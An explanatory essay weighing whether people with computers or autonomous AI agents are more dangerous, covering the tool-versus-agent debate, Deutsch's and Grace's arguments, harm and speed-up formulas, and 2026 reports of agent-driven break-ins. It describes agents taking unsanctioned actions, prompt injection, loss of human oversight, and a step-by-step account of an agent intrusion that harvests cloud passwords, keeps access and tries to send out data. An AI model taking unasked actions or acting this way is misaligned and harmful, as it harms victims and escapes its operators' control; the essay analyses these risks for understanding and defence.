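# Are people with computers or autonomous AI agents the greater danger, and which can be secured better?

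## What exactly is being compared?

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of steps with software tools, such as a web browser or an email program, without a person approving each step. An AI tool answers or calculates when asked and leaves the decision and the action to a person. For example, a chatbot that drafts a reply to a letter from the bank is an AI tool, while a system that opens the inbox, writes the reply and sends it is an AI agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that companies released AI agents at a sharply rising rate in 2025. It adds that agents differ from earlier generative AI in an important way because they can take actions that directly affect the systems they connect to.

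People have used ordinary computers for theft, spying and sabotage for decades. One dispute about AI agents is how much danger they add to what people with computers can already do. Another is whether AI systems are easier to watch and stop than people. Both are awkward to discuss in everyday language because the two sides of the comparison overlap. If a thief uses AI agents to steal, the danger comes from both the person and the agents.

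### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the distinction between tools and agents central to this debate. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with AI vastly more intelligent than people. One of his objections was that the charity assumed such an AI would be an agent with its own goals. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, ignore it or change the settings.

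Karnofsky described AI tools and AI agents as each following two instructions. The first instruction, which they share, is to work out from the available data which action would score highest on some measure. An AI tool then explains that action to the user, along with its likely consequences and the main alternatives, while an AI agent carries it out. All the intelligence can be in the first instruction, so a tool can be as intelligent as an agent. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the two instructions in most or all modern software, and that a very capable AI would be far safer as a tool, because people could inspect its reasoning before anything happened. He also saw no reason to expect such a tool to deceive its user, since it would have no goal that deception could advance.

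Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered him the same year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012). He doubted that people could check what a very capable tool told them. A chess computer's full reason for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. The user has to take the advice on faith, so the user's approval is a weak protection. Yudkowsky also pointed out that much software already acts without asking. For example, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

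In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern added the economic argument that AI tools tend to become AI agents because users and markets reward the change, whatever the designers intended. Waiting for a person takes time, and the wait matters more as the machine improves. If human checking takes up half the time needed for a decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. An owner who wants a larger speedup has to remove the person from the process.

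These objections don't eliminate the distinction between a tool and an agent, but they change where it lies. Whether something is a tool or an agent depends on how people have arranged the work around a model, which they can change in an afternoon. If a person approves every suggestion without reading it, the model is in practice an agent. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), an agent's autonomy depends on how someone has configured the system, and the software tools connected to it determine which actions it can take. ChatGPT, for example, can read a user's Google Drive only if the user has connected it.

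*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports that the exact definition of an AI agent remains unsettled. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions from computer science and found that all of them include autonomy. They understand autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and place it on a scale that starts with systems that can act only as their user dictates. An agent that asks before every payment would sit lower on such a scale than one that can pay without asking.

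Some people reject the word "agent" for AI. Margaryan (2025) argues in *AI is not an agent* that agency requires forethought, intention and self-reflection, which machines lack, and that calling AI anything other than a tool takes attention away from the humans who should control it. This is a serious point about minds and responsibility, but it matters less for comparing dangers, because a program that deletes a hospital's files does the same damage whether or not it intended anything. The definition at the head of this section depends only on what the system does, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't require human-like mental states either.

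### Who chose the aim, and who carries out the steps

Karnofsky's distinction is based on who carries out an action, regardless of who wanted it. An AI tool that works as designed can still give a burglar good advice, and Gwern notes that even a safe tool can be misused. The word "autonomous" is similarly unclear about who wanted the action, because people apply it both to attacks that a criminal ordered and AI agents carried out, and to attacks that nobody ordered. The difference matters for preventing the next attack, because there is a criminal to find only in the first case.

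Asking separately about the aim and the steps gives three cases. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses the task of arranging an overseas holiday to show what AI agents do, and the same example can illustrate all three cases.

| Case | Who chose the aim? | Who carries out the steps? | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person does the work | A person | A person, perhaps with advice from an AI tool | A mother asks a chatbot about hotels, compares its suggestions and books one herself |
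| A person directs AI agents | A person | One or more AI agents | She gives an AI agent her dates and budget, and it books the flights and the hotel |
| An AI agent acts unasked | No person asked for this step | An AI agent | She tells the AI agent to list three hotels and book nothing, and it books a room on her card |

The mother is the operator in the last two rows, the person or group that sets an AI agent to work. The booking she ruled out is an unsanctioned action, a step an AI agent takes that its operator neither asked for nor allowed. A human-directed attack is one whose aim a person chose, no matter who or what carries it out, so it can fall in either of the first two rows.

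Real events do not always sort themselves so neatly, and a few borderline situations come up often:

- A person follows bad advice from an AI tool. The person still did the work, because the decision was theirs. The usual vocabulary blurs this. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, contrast malicious use with malfunction, and their definition of malfunction covers both a tool's wrong answer and an agent's unwanted deed.
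- The operator gives a loose instruction and dislikes the result. If the mother asks for the cheapest room in town and gets one above a nightclub, the AI agent stayed within the request. If it lowers the price by using a stranger's loyalty account, it did not.
- An outsider hides instructions in a web page, and an AI agent that reads the page obeys them. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The operator never allowed the step, so it is an unsanctioned action, but a person did choose the aim, so it is also a human-directed attack. For the purpose of comparing dangers it belongs with people directing AI agents, even though the agent was someone else's.
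- A criminal sends AI agents against one company and they go on to break into another that the criminal never mentioned. The break-in at the intended target is the criminal's doing. The other is an agent acting unasked, in the same incident.

### A simple measure of danger

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. For a comparison it helps to split that a little further. Over a year,

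**expected harm = N × p × D**

where *N* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the average damage per success. Suppose that thieves make 1,000 attempts a year against a company, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs £10,000. (The figures are invented.) The expected harm is £200,000 a year. Because the terms multiply, modest changes add up quickly: doubling all three raises the harm eightfold, to £1.6 million.

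*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calculates the number of attacks, *N*, by multiplying the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes, so AI can raise *N* by adding attackers or by enabling existing ones to make more attempts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calculates the chance of success, *p*, from the probability of success at each tactic the attack requires, which makes *p* sensitive to skill. If an attack needs five steps in a row, an attacker with an 80 per cent chance at each step succeeds about 33 per cent of the time, while one with a 95 per cent chance at each succeeds about 77 per cent of the time.

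When an AI agent acts unasked, a potentially harmful step outside its instructions counts as an attempt. *N* is then the number of tasks that operators give to AI agents, times the share of those tasks in which an agent takes such a step. If that happens in one task out of 100,000, ten million tasks produce 100 attempts. An attempt succeeds if it gets past whatever limits surround the agent and does harm.

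The properties that people argue about enter the formula in different places:

- Speed mainly raises *N*, since a faster attacker gets through more targets in a day. It can also raise *p*, if the attack is over before the defenders have noticed it.
- Skill mainly raises *p*. It can raise *D* as well, by putting richer and better-defended victims within reach, and it raises *N* when AI supplies the skill to people who could not have tried before.
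- Motive affects *N*, because most people who could commit a crime never try. It also affects *D*: an extortionist wants the victim to be able to pay, while a saboteur may want the greatest possible damage. For an AI agent acting unasked, the place of motive in the formula goes to the rate at which the agent oversteps its instructions.
- Security can lower any of the three. Closing a criminal's account reduces *N*, asking for a code as well as a password reduces *p*, and offline backups reduce *D*.

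An average doesn't show how bad the worst outcome could be, so the worst case needs to be considered separately. The same company might face a different threat, with one attempt a year, a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, and damage of £1 billion. The expected harm is again £200,000 a year. The company can budget for the thieves, but the rarer event would probably destroy it. Two people can therefore accept the same estimates and reasonably disagree about which danger is greater, if one is concerned with the average and the other with the worst case.

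"Greater danger" can also mean either more harm in total or more harm per person or agent. So many people have computers that they could account for most of the harm in a given year even if a single AI agent were far more dangerous than a single person. Policy questions usually concern a third measure, which Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk. It is the risk that releasing a model adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies.

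### Some security terms

Arguments about control use a handful of technical terms.

- A hosted model runs on the servers of its provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it. The provider can log its use and cut it off.
- An open-weight model is a model whose files anyone can download and run on their own machines. Nobody can recall the copies once they are out.
- Safeguards are the training, filters and account rules meant to stop a model from being used for harm. Bengio and colleagues note that users can remove them much more easily from an open-weight model than from one that the developer keeps to itself.
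- A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a program away from outside systems. It suits testing better than daily work, since an AI agent that books holidays has to reach the booking site.
- Breakout time is the time from an intruder's first entry into a network to the move to a second machine, a measure that the security company CrowdStrike (2026) publishes. It tells defenders roughly how long they have to confine a break-in to one machine.
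- Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs. The holiday agent might get a payment card with a low limit and no access to the family's savings. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, lists privilege escalation, in which a program or user gains more access than it should have, among the risks of AI agents.

### The two disputes

People disagree about how the danger changes when AI agents take over the steps. Some hold that an AI agent adds little to a person with powerful tools, partly because people with good enough tools could match an independent AI. Others hold that an agent's speed, skill and independence make it more dangerous. Part of the disagreement is about human-directed attacks, and how far *N*, *p* and *D* rise when a person hands the work to AI agents. The rest is about unsanctioned actions, which add harm that no person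 set out to cause. Someone could consistently think that AI agents make criminals much more dangerous but rarely do harm unasked, or the reverse.

The two sides disagree about whether people or AI agents are easier to watch and stop. One side argues that a company hosting a model on its own servers can keep records and shut off access, whereas nobody can monitor what individuals do on their own computers as closely. The other side answers that records help only if someone recognises the harm in time, and that the fear of prison and other restraints on people may not affect an AI agent.

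Who is acting and who owns the machine can vary independently, but the usual comparison, between a company's AI and an individual's laptop, changes both at once. A person planning a fraud may ask a hosted model for help and leave a record with the provider. An AI agent may run on an open-weight model on someone's home computer, with no provider to keep records or cut it off.

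## Would people with good tools be a match for an independent AI?

If people with good tools could do whatever an independent AI can do, AI agents might make crime cheaper or more frequent, but they would hardly be a new kind of danger. David Deutsch and Katja Grace have both defended versions of that premise. Deutsch argues from the theory of computation that no AI could have a thought that people could not have. Grace makes the more modest claim that AI agents may not be much better at important tasks than people with AI tools.

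### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch is a physicist at Oxford who founded the field of quantum computation. His claim is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can create new explanations as people do. He made the case in the essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) and explained it more slowly in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He seems to hold the same view now. In February, the host of the podcast episode *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* (2026) introduced him as believing that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans.

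The argument has five steps:

1. Thinking is a form of computation, whether it happens in a brain or in a machine.
2. A brain is a universal computer. Given enough time and memory, it can carry out any program that any other computer can carry out.
3. A machine can therefore surpass a brain only in speed and memory.
4. People can add speed and memory to their own thinking, using the same technology that makes the machine fast.
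5. So people can think anything that an AGI can think, and an AGI is no more dangerous in kind than a person.

A person with a pencil, enough paper and a list of instructions can work through any computer program by hand, which makes step 2 more plausible. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, another podcast interview, Deutsch points out that mental arithmetic is enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. On this view, a brain, a chess engine and a language model are equivalent as hardware and differ only in their programs.

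Deutsch argues that if certain ideas needed special hardware, people who lacked it could have it added to their brains. He was answering a view that he told Patel is something like the astronomer Martin Rees's: apes cannot comprehend quantum mechanics, and extraterrestrials might comprehend things that no human could. Deutsch says any special part of a brain, for mathematical insight or even for love, would itself be a computer that exchanged electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job.

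A person could still run a program without understanding what it does. A child can follow the steps of long division without knowing why they work, and a person who executed an AGI's program with a pencil might reach its conclusions without grasping any of them. Deutsch's answer, which he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper, is that the only way any thinking being can create understanding is to guess at explanations and then criticise the guesses. This premise is less secure than the one about hardware, because Deutsch himself says that nobody yet understands, even in principle, what kind of program an AGI would be.

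His argument also applies less directly to the AI agents of 2026 than it first appears to. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a summary by Deutsch and Siskin of one of his talks, claims that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. He told Sana's interviewers that large language models are very useful but almost the opposite of an AGI. If he is right, present AI agents are not people, and his reassurances about people don't apply to them. He would presumably add that agents without creativity are easier to outwit. But a good deal of harm, such as theft using a stolen password, requires no creativity.

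### Understanding in time

Deutsch says that a brain can run any program if we ignore limits of speed and memory, but he acknowledges that these limits matter a lot. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. He says that for some lists, people could not find the answer within the age of the universe.

Much more ordinary computations are also out of reach for a person without a machine. A laptop does a billion elementary steps in about a second. A person doing one step a second with a pencil, without sleeping, would need almost 32 years to do the same.

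Patel also questioned whether people with very low literacy could learn to explain quantum computing. He cited a survey in which between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans fell into the lowest level of literacy, unable to do things like add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said they could learn. He argued that an obstacle affecting so many people cannot be a defect in their brains, so it must lie in what they have learned and what they want. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Some of his relatives, by contrast, had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak.

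Patel was not persuaded, because the IQ scores of identical twins who grow up in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, which he took as a sign that hardware matters. Deutsch suggested that parents might unknowingly respond to some unidentified trait that twins share. This is possible, but as Patel said, it requires parents to reliably detect a trait that scientists have missed.

Which of them is right about the twins may not matter for comparing dangers. Even on Deutsch's account, the learning takes motivation and time, and a hospital whose network is under attack tonight has to rely on what its staff already know. The chance that an attack succeeds, *p* in the formula for expected harm, depends on what attackers and defenders can do at the time. The two sides could therefore be very unevenly matched even if each could eventually understand whatever the other can.

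Deutsch makes a good point that time also limits machines. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker agreed that a fast thinker must still wait for events in the world. A clinical trial, for example, takes as long as the patients take to get better or worse. An AI trying to improve its own hardware would have to do experiments, so Deutsch regards runaway self-improvement as one of the least plausible parts of stories about AI catastrophe.

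The delay protects some fields more than others. Deutsch told Sana that an astronomer who needs three years of data from a satellite will wait three years whatever the hardware, while a pure mathematician who thinks ten times as fast will get ten times as much thinking done. Searching for software flaws seems closer to the mathematician's case, because an attacker can often test a guess on a copy of the program within seconds. Someone developing a new physical weapon would have to wait for experiments, as the astronomer waits for data.

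### Adding to a brain

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that people could expand the speed and memory of their brains easily and without limit. Patel also said he doubted this, but the conversation moved on before he developed the point.

Deutsch told Sana that a very fast AGI is simply an AGI with a fast computer, and "a human can have a fast computer." He notes in his essay that people have used technology to help them think since they invented writing and tallying. He estimates that language models let him write about twice as fast as before.

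All of these external aids speed up calculating, searching and drafting, but not the person's own thinking. This is a serious problem for Deutsch because of his distinction between AI and AGI. He holds that people create explanations and that present computers do not. A fast laptop therefore speeds up only the uncreative part of a person's work, whereas faster hardware would speed up an AGI's creativity. To keep up with an AGI, people would have to speed up their own creative thinking, either with devices joined to the brain or by running their minds on computers.

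Deutsch describes digital immortality as on the horizon for humans, perhaps sooner than AGI. If he is right about the order, people might be as fast as AGIs by the time the first AGI exists. But the theory of computation only shows that such a technology is possible, not how to build it or when it will arrive. A gap of even a few decades between fast AGIs and fast people would be long enough for the difference to matter.

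If people did get their extensions, criminals could buy them too. An AGI would then be no more dangerous than a person, but partly because people had become much more dangerous. Knowing that the two were equally dangerous would not be enough to tell whether the total danger had grown.

### Equal range and equal danger

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the physicist Anthony Aguirre asked the host to imagine a copy of Aguirre that ran a thousand times faster, in body and mind. Aguirre thought that the host, and even the United States government, would basically be unable to control it. The copy would fit a year of thinking into less than nine hours. It could think only what the original could, so any extra danger would come from speed alone. Deutsch can reply only that the copy's guards would run faster too, which returns the argument to step 4.

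Motive is the other reason to doubt that equal range means equal danger. In a conversation with Deutsch, Pinker followed the philosopher David Hume in treating a system's goals as separate from its intelligence. He drew the comforting conclusion that people could build a very capable AI that was content to serve them. But if goals and intelligence are separate, a very capable AI could just as well have goals that harm people, even if it understood everything they do.

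Deutsch denies that the two are so separate, because nobody can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will require. He said that no one in 1900 who wanted abundant electricity would have predicted that the answer involved uranium, so a machine unable to think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker granted that the machine would need unrestricted knowledge, but asked why it would need unrestricted goals. Deutsch answered that a creative system needs values to choose which lines of inquiry to pursue, and that it will eventually reach a dead end unless it can change those values.

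Deutsch holds that confining a mind's creativity to one narrow direction makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. If so, an AI with one fixed, harmful goal would tend to get stuck when its victims did something unexpected. If AI agents with fixed goals regularly overcome surprises, he is wrong, at least for the kinds of surprise that attackers and defenders create.

Deutsch would treat AGIs that can choose their own values as people and bring them up as members of society. He told Walker that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society, which would be around 80 people in a world of eight billion. His figure is a rough guess, and there is no particular reason to expect the same rate in AI systems. Children also differ from one another, but if a company runs a million copies of one AI, a dangerous flaw in one is likely to be in all of them.

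Deutsch told Sana that an AGI would rarely want to clone itself, since the clone would need its own computer and two identical workers would compete for the same job. This argument applies to a person who owns property and looks for work, but not to a hosted model, which a provider can run in as many copies as its customers will pay for. Copies run by a gang also wouldn't compete with each other if each attacked a different company.

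Deutsch thinks AGIs could be dangerous. In his view, making them perform huge computations for others would be slavery, and if AGI ever brings disaster, the most plausible cause is a slave revolt. So on his account, an AGI is as safe as a person only if people treat it as one. Pinker would prefer to avoid the problem by building AI as tools instead of agents or rivals. Grace addresses whether that would mean giving up much capability.

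### Grace's argument

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) lists gaps Grace sees in the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's survival. One is that people often compare a future AI agent with an unaided human, when she thinks they should compare it with a human who has the best AI tools of the day. An AI agent that made art would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 with an image generator.

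Unlike Deutsch, Grace makes no claim about the limits of thought, and she allows that agents might turn out to be overwhelmingly better. She considers three advantages that an agent may have over a person with an AI tool:

- There may be no equivalent tool. Perhaps training a sufficiently capable system unavoidably produces an agent.
- An agent knows the final goal at every stage of the work, so it can make each small choice with that goal in view. A tool that handles one part of the job may not know what the part is for.
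- A mind can use its own abilities more smoothly than it can use a separate tool. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head will do it more often than someone who has to find a calculator.

Grace is unsure whether the lack of an equivalent tool or the knowledge of the final goal matters much. She thinks using abilities more smoothly helps mainly in brief, fast and unimportant tasks. Mental arithmetic helps with buying cheaper groceries, but anyone making a large financial decision has time to get out a calculator. If she is right, AI agents would have substantial advantages in quick dealings with people and in rapidly changing strategic situations, but people with AI tools would still do most of the large, one-off tasks, such as advanced science.

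With a smaller gap, AI systems would also be under less pressure to accumulate power, and any loss of human control would be slower. Governments could perhaps offset the remaining gap by subsidising human involvement or putting AI systems at an economic disadvantage.

Two other parts of her essay support the same conclusion. In one, she argues that a person's power comes largely from the society around them. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, because the American draws on the accumulated knowledge and cooperation of millions of people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously brilliant John von Neumann working on it. So we should not expect an agent somewhat cleverer than one person to outdo a whole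 society.

The other is about room for improvement. No machine can beat the best human players at noughts and crosses, because they already play it perfectly. Grace guesses that most important tasks can be done much better than humans do them, but she doesn't think this is obvious. She notes that being slightly better than an opponent can matter a lot in a contest, though both sides may improve and leave their relative positions unchanged.

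Crime and computer intrusion are difficult cases for her argument. A computer break-in is a contest that often involves the fast-changing situations in which she expects agents to do best, but planning a fraud over several months is closer to the large tasks for which she thinks tools will suffice. Her argument may therefore hold for much of the economy but fail for some of the attacks that worry people most.

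### The replies to Grace, and Gwern's case for agents

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied briefly to Grace's essay on Twitter. He agreed that narrow systems that don't really pursue goals can exist, but said they won't matter. He also said that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, show that thinking can unlock enormous powers. He presumably meant that nature contains machinery far beyond current engineering, which a good enough mind could learn to build. Finally, he said that people cannot combine into superintelligent corporations.

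The ribosome shows that a remarkable technology is physically possible, but not that an AI agent would master it before a large group of people with AI tools did. Soares's claim about corporations addresses this, since it implies a limit on what people can achieve by working together, but his reply was short and gave no argument for the claim.

A simpler problem with Grace's comparison is that AI agents can also use tools, work in groups and draw on much of the same accumulated knowledge. Grace accepts most of this, and her best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. She places more weight on society's ability to withhold money, legal rights and positions of power from them. But an agent working for a criminal needs none of these in its own name, because the criminal can lend it a bank account.

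Gwern, in the essay on why AI tools tend to become agents, disputes the central point of Grace's comparison. Gwern argues that agents will avoid the delay of waiting for human approval and will also think better, because thinking well involves choosing which data to study, how long to work on a problem, when to look something up and which experiment would be most informative. A system that learns to make these choices will tend to learn more, and reach better answers, than one that processes whatever a person gives it. Similarly, a doctor who can order a blood test will diagnose better than an equally clever doctor who has to work from a fixed set of notes.

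If Gwern is right, agents will become more intelligent than tools, and the gap will appear in advanced science as well as in quick exchanges. That would add to the market pressure to turn tools into agents.

Grace gives some reasons to expect weaker pressure to make AI independent. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. They have even more reason to be wary of AI systems, whose values nobody can yet verify. The most profitable AI might therefore be only moderately independent. She adds that this would probably still be more independence than is best for society, since some of the harm falls on others. This applies especially to criminals, because a thief won't compensate the people his agent harms, as a bank may have to.

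The Singapore Consensus reported a sharp rise in releases of AI agents during 2025, which fits Gwern's prediction about what companies would sell. The rise is weaker evidence about whether agents are more capable than people with good tools. Customers may buy an agent because it costs less than an employee, even if an employee with a good AI tool would do the job better.

For human-directed attacks, though, comparing agents with people who use tools is somewhat artificial, because a criminal who finds that agents work better can use agents. The result matters more to those who want to keep people in charge of each step, because it shows how much they would give up by doing so. If tools are nearly as good as agents, a company can also avoid most of the danger of unsanctioned actions by choosing tools, without giving up much.

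### What would decide it

Several facts would help to settle these disagreements, and most of them are measurable:

- How much better an AI agent does than skilled people who use the same model as a tool, with equal time and money. Grace expects a small gap on large tasks, and Gwern expects a significant one. The most relevant tests would involve break-ins and fraud, along with the defence against them.
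- Whether the gap grows as models improve. A small gap today would be little comfort if people contributed less with each new model.
- How AI agents with a fixed goal cope with obstacles that nobody prepared them for. Deutsch's view implies that they should often get stuck.
- How far people can speed up their own thinking. Evidence that a device had made someone reason several times faster would strengthen Deutsch's case considerably. Faster typing or searching would not.
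- How often AI agents take harmful steps that nobody asked for, and whether copies of the same agent tend to do so together. Equal ability would mean equal danger only if these rates were similar to those of people in comparable jobs.
- What buyers choose when mistakes are expensive. If hospitals and banks keep paying for AI tools after capable agents are on the market, Grace's point about trust has some force. If they switch as soon as agents become cheaper, Gwern's account of the market looks right.

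## How much do speed and numbers add to the danger?

Even if people with good tools could match anything an AI agent can do, the agent might do it sooner and in many more places at once. Readers of Karnofsky's 2012 essay argued in the comments about how much this would matter. One expected people to cancel much of an AI's advantage by using the same software. For example, if an AI found a way to predict financial markets, many human traders could run the same program, and their trades would make the markets harder for the AI to predict.

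Another reader replied that the people would slow the software down. High-frequency trading programs buy and sell within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to understand or check a trade. The reader expected the same elsewhere as machines improved, and gave the example of an AI that designs advertisements 3,600 times as fast as a person, doing an hour's work in one second. A manager who needs a minute to judge each advertisement would find about 60 more waiting every time she finished one. She could leave the AI idle most of the time, or stop judging individual advertisements and approve whole campaigns. The reader thought that in practice she would end up handing over the whole advertising company.

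The first reader wasn't sure that the delay mattered so much, and asked what would run a thousand times faster if people combined the AI's methods with an army of robot scientists. The question is fair, because even a fast thinker has to wait for experiments, as Deutsch points out. But this reader accepted that there was a strong economic case for moving quickly from tools to agents.

### Amdahl's law

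The second reader was applying Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. When only part of a job gets faster, the part that stays slow limits the whole. In symbols,

**S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)**

where *S* is how many times faster the whole job runs, *p* is the share of the original working time that speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that share runs. (This *p* is a share of time. It has nothing to do with the chance of success in the formula for expected harm.)

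If a job takes a person 100 hours, an AI agent that works 100 times as fast can finish it alone in one hour. If a person still has to do 10 of the hours, the agent's share of the work, *p*, is 0.9. The other 90 hours shrink to 54 minutes, so the job takes 10.9 hours and gets done about 9 times as fast. If the person does only one hour, *p* is 0.99, and the job takes just under two hours, about 50 times as fast.

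The table gives the speed-up of the whole job for agents of different speeds.

| Share of the original time that stays human | Agent 2 times as fast | Agent 100 times as fast | Agent 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent (*p* = 0.9) | 1.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1 per cent (*p* = 0.99) | 2.0 | 50 | 91 |
| None (*p* = 1) | 2 | 100 | 1,000 |

When a person still does a tenth of a job, handing that tenth to an agent twice as fast as a person speeds up the whole job by about 10 per cent. If the agent is 100 times as fast, the same change makes the job about 11 times as fast. This is the arithmetic behind Gwern's argument that the owner of a faster machine has more reason to stop approving its steps.

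Better tools could also shorten the checking. An AI tool might summarise an agent's last thousand steps in a paragraph for the operator to approve. The operator would then be trusting the summary without checking it, which was Yudkowsky's objection to relying on a very capable tool's advice.

Some companies already let AI agents act outside their assigned job without waiting for a person's approval. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January about how their companies handle such actions. According to PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents*, 38 per cent wait for a person to approve the action, while 24 per cent only log it.

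An attacker can direct AI agents and lose very little of their speed. For example, a break-in might take a person 200 hours. If the attacker spends 20 minutes choosing the target and answering a few questions, and agents do the rest 100 times as fast as a person, the attack takes about 2 hours and 20 minutes, which is still about 86 times as fast as a person working alone.

Several attacks in 2026 roughly followed this pattern. Vapor Panda, a spying group that CrowdStrike links to China, used agents against more than 200 organisations in October. Its operator stepped in at decision points, as Help Net Security reported in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). A Russian-speaking group started a seven-stage attack with one command, according to kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер* (2026).

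Rohit Nambiar, an analyst at Google, said there was no evidence yet of hacking with no person involved, iTnews reported in *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. But if Amdahl's law is a good guide, a person who only sets the goal and settles a few questions hardly slows the attack.

### How fast agents have attacked

Most of the measurements come from companies that sell protection. CrowdStrike sells software that detects break-ins, and Amazon sells security services along with its cloud computing. Both gain if customers worry about fast attackers. Their figures may well be right, but their meaning depends on what each one measures.

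Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that an attacker at a keyboard typically gives up to 40 commands an hour, but that the rate could exceed 1,500 with ARTEX, as The Vanguard USA reported in *CrowdStrike* (2026). ARTEX is a program that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides a break-in among several agents. Its developer offered it for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

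Meyers told Nicole's outlet that another group, Vault Panda, had an agent that worked at a similar rate, running 1,100 commands in 58 minutes (*Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*, 2026). The outlet disclosed that CrowdStrike had sponsored its coverage of the event. If an operator had spent ten seconds approving each command, the approvals alone would have taken about three hours.

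These figures suggest that *s* is somewhere near 40 for this kind of work. But a command is a poor unit of progress, because an agent can issue hundreds that achieve nothing. In September, Amazon found an unprotected server belonging to attackers who had given AI agents a list of university addresses and told them to gain control of the machines. IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* describes very uneven results:

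- Against a medical imaging program, the agents took about 11 minutes to get from mapping the program's functions to writing files on its server without permission. They used a flaw that nobody had published before.
- Against a database, they spent about 16 hours on 148 actions and failed. That is about nine actions an hour, well below the rate Meyers gives for a person, although one action may involve more than one command.
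- Against another server, they tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords in over six hours, and none worked.

Breakout time is a closer measure of an attacker's progress. CrowdStrike's announcement of its 2026 Global Threat Report, which Express Computer carried as *2026 Crowdstrike global threat report* (2026), gave an average of 29 minutes for criminal break-ins in 2025 and a fastest time of 27 seconds. CrowdStrike called the average a 65 per cent increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

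CrowdStrike credits AI with much of the change, but the average covers criminals of every kind, with or without agents. It was also falling long before criminals had agents. In 2018 it was 1 hour and 58 minutes, according to iXBT's *Старые системы киберзащиты не успевают за атаками* (2026), and by 2024 it had dropped by more than half. Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, adds that attackers in 2025 mainly used AI to improve existing methods, such as by writing more convincing phishing emails. The 29-minute average is therefore weak evidence about what agents add, though it does show how little time defenders had in 2025, when many still took hours to respond.

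The AI agents that investigators have timed are very fast, but their attacks still took minutes or hours. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, was exaggerating when he told the company's conference in September that attackers working at the speed of an AI model leave no breakout time (reported by IT Brew in *CrowdStrike CEO*).

Amazon has the most detailed timing of a single agent. It runs a network of decoy servers called MadPot, which imitate real systems so that Amazon can study the intruders. One decoy posed as a server that gives AI models access to software tools. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) describes what followed:

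1. The intruder asked for a list of the decoy's tools. Within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, it correctly used the one that supplied cloud passwords.
2. It tested the passwords within ten seconds and soon opened a second connection to the machine.
3. It scheduled tasks that would keep its access alive, and mapped the storage and user accounts.
4. It tried five ways of sending data out, and changed its method when one failed.

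The intruder took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes and made no typing errors. About a quarter of the actions came within half a second of the previous one. The longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the intruder changed strategy.

Amazon is only moderately confident that the intruder was an autonomous agent. It reasons that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have mistyped something, and that an ordinary script could have worked as fast but could not have figured out the tools. This seems a good argument, though it doesn't rule out a person occasionally instructing the agent. The data were fake, as Clubic notes in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026), and Amazon had built the decoy to attract intruders. The 12.7 minutes are therefore evidence of how quickly an agent can work once it is inside, but not much evidence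 of its chances against a well-defended company.

The FBI, which doesn't sell security products, warned in November that some break-ins with ARTEX had taken under three hours from choosing a target to gaining high-level access. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes the alert. The FBI's figure may not be independent evidence, because Microsoft, which does sell security products, had published the same figure in October.

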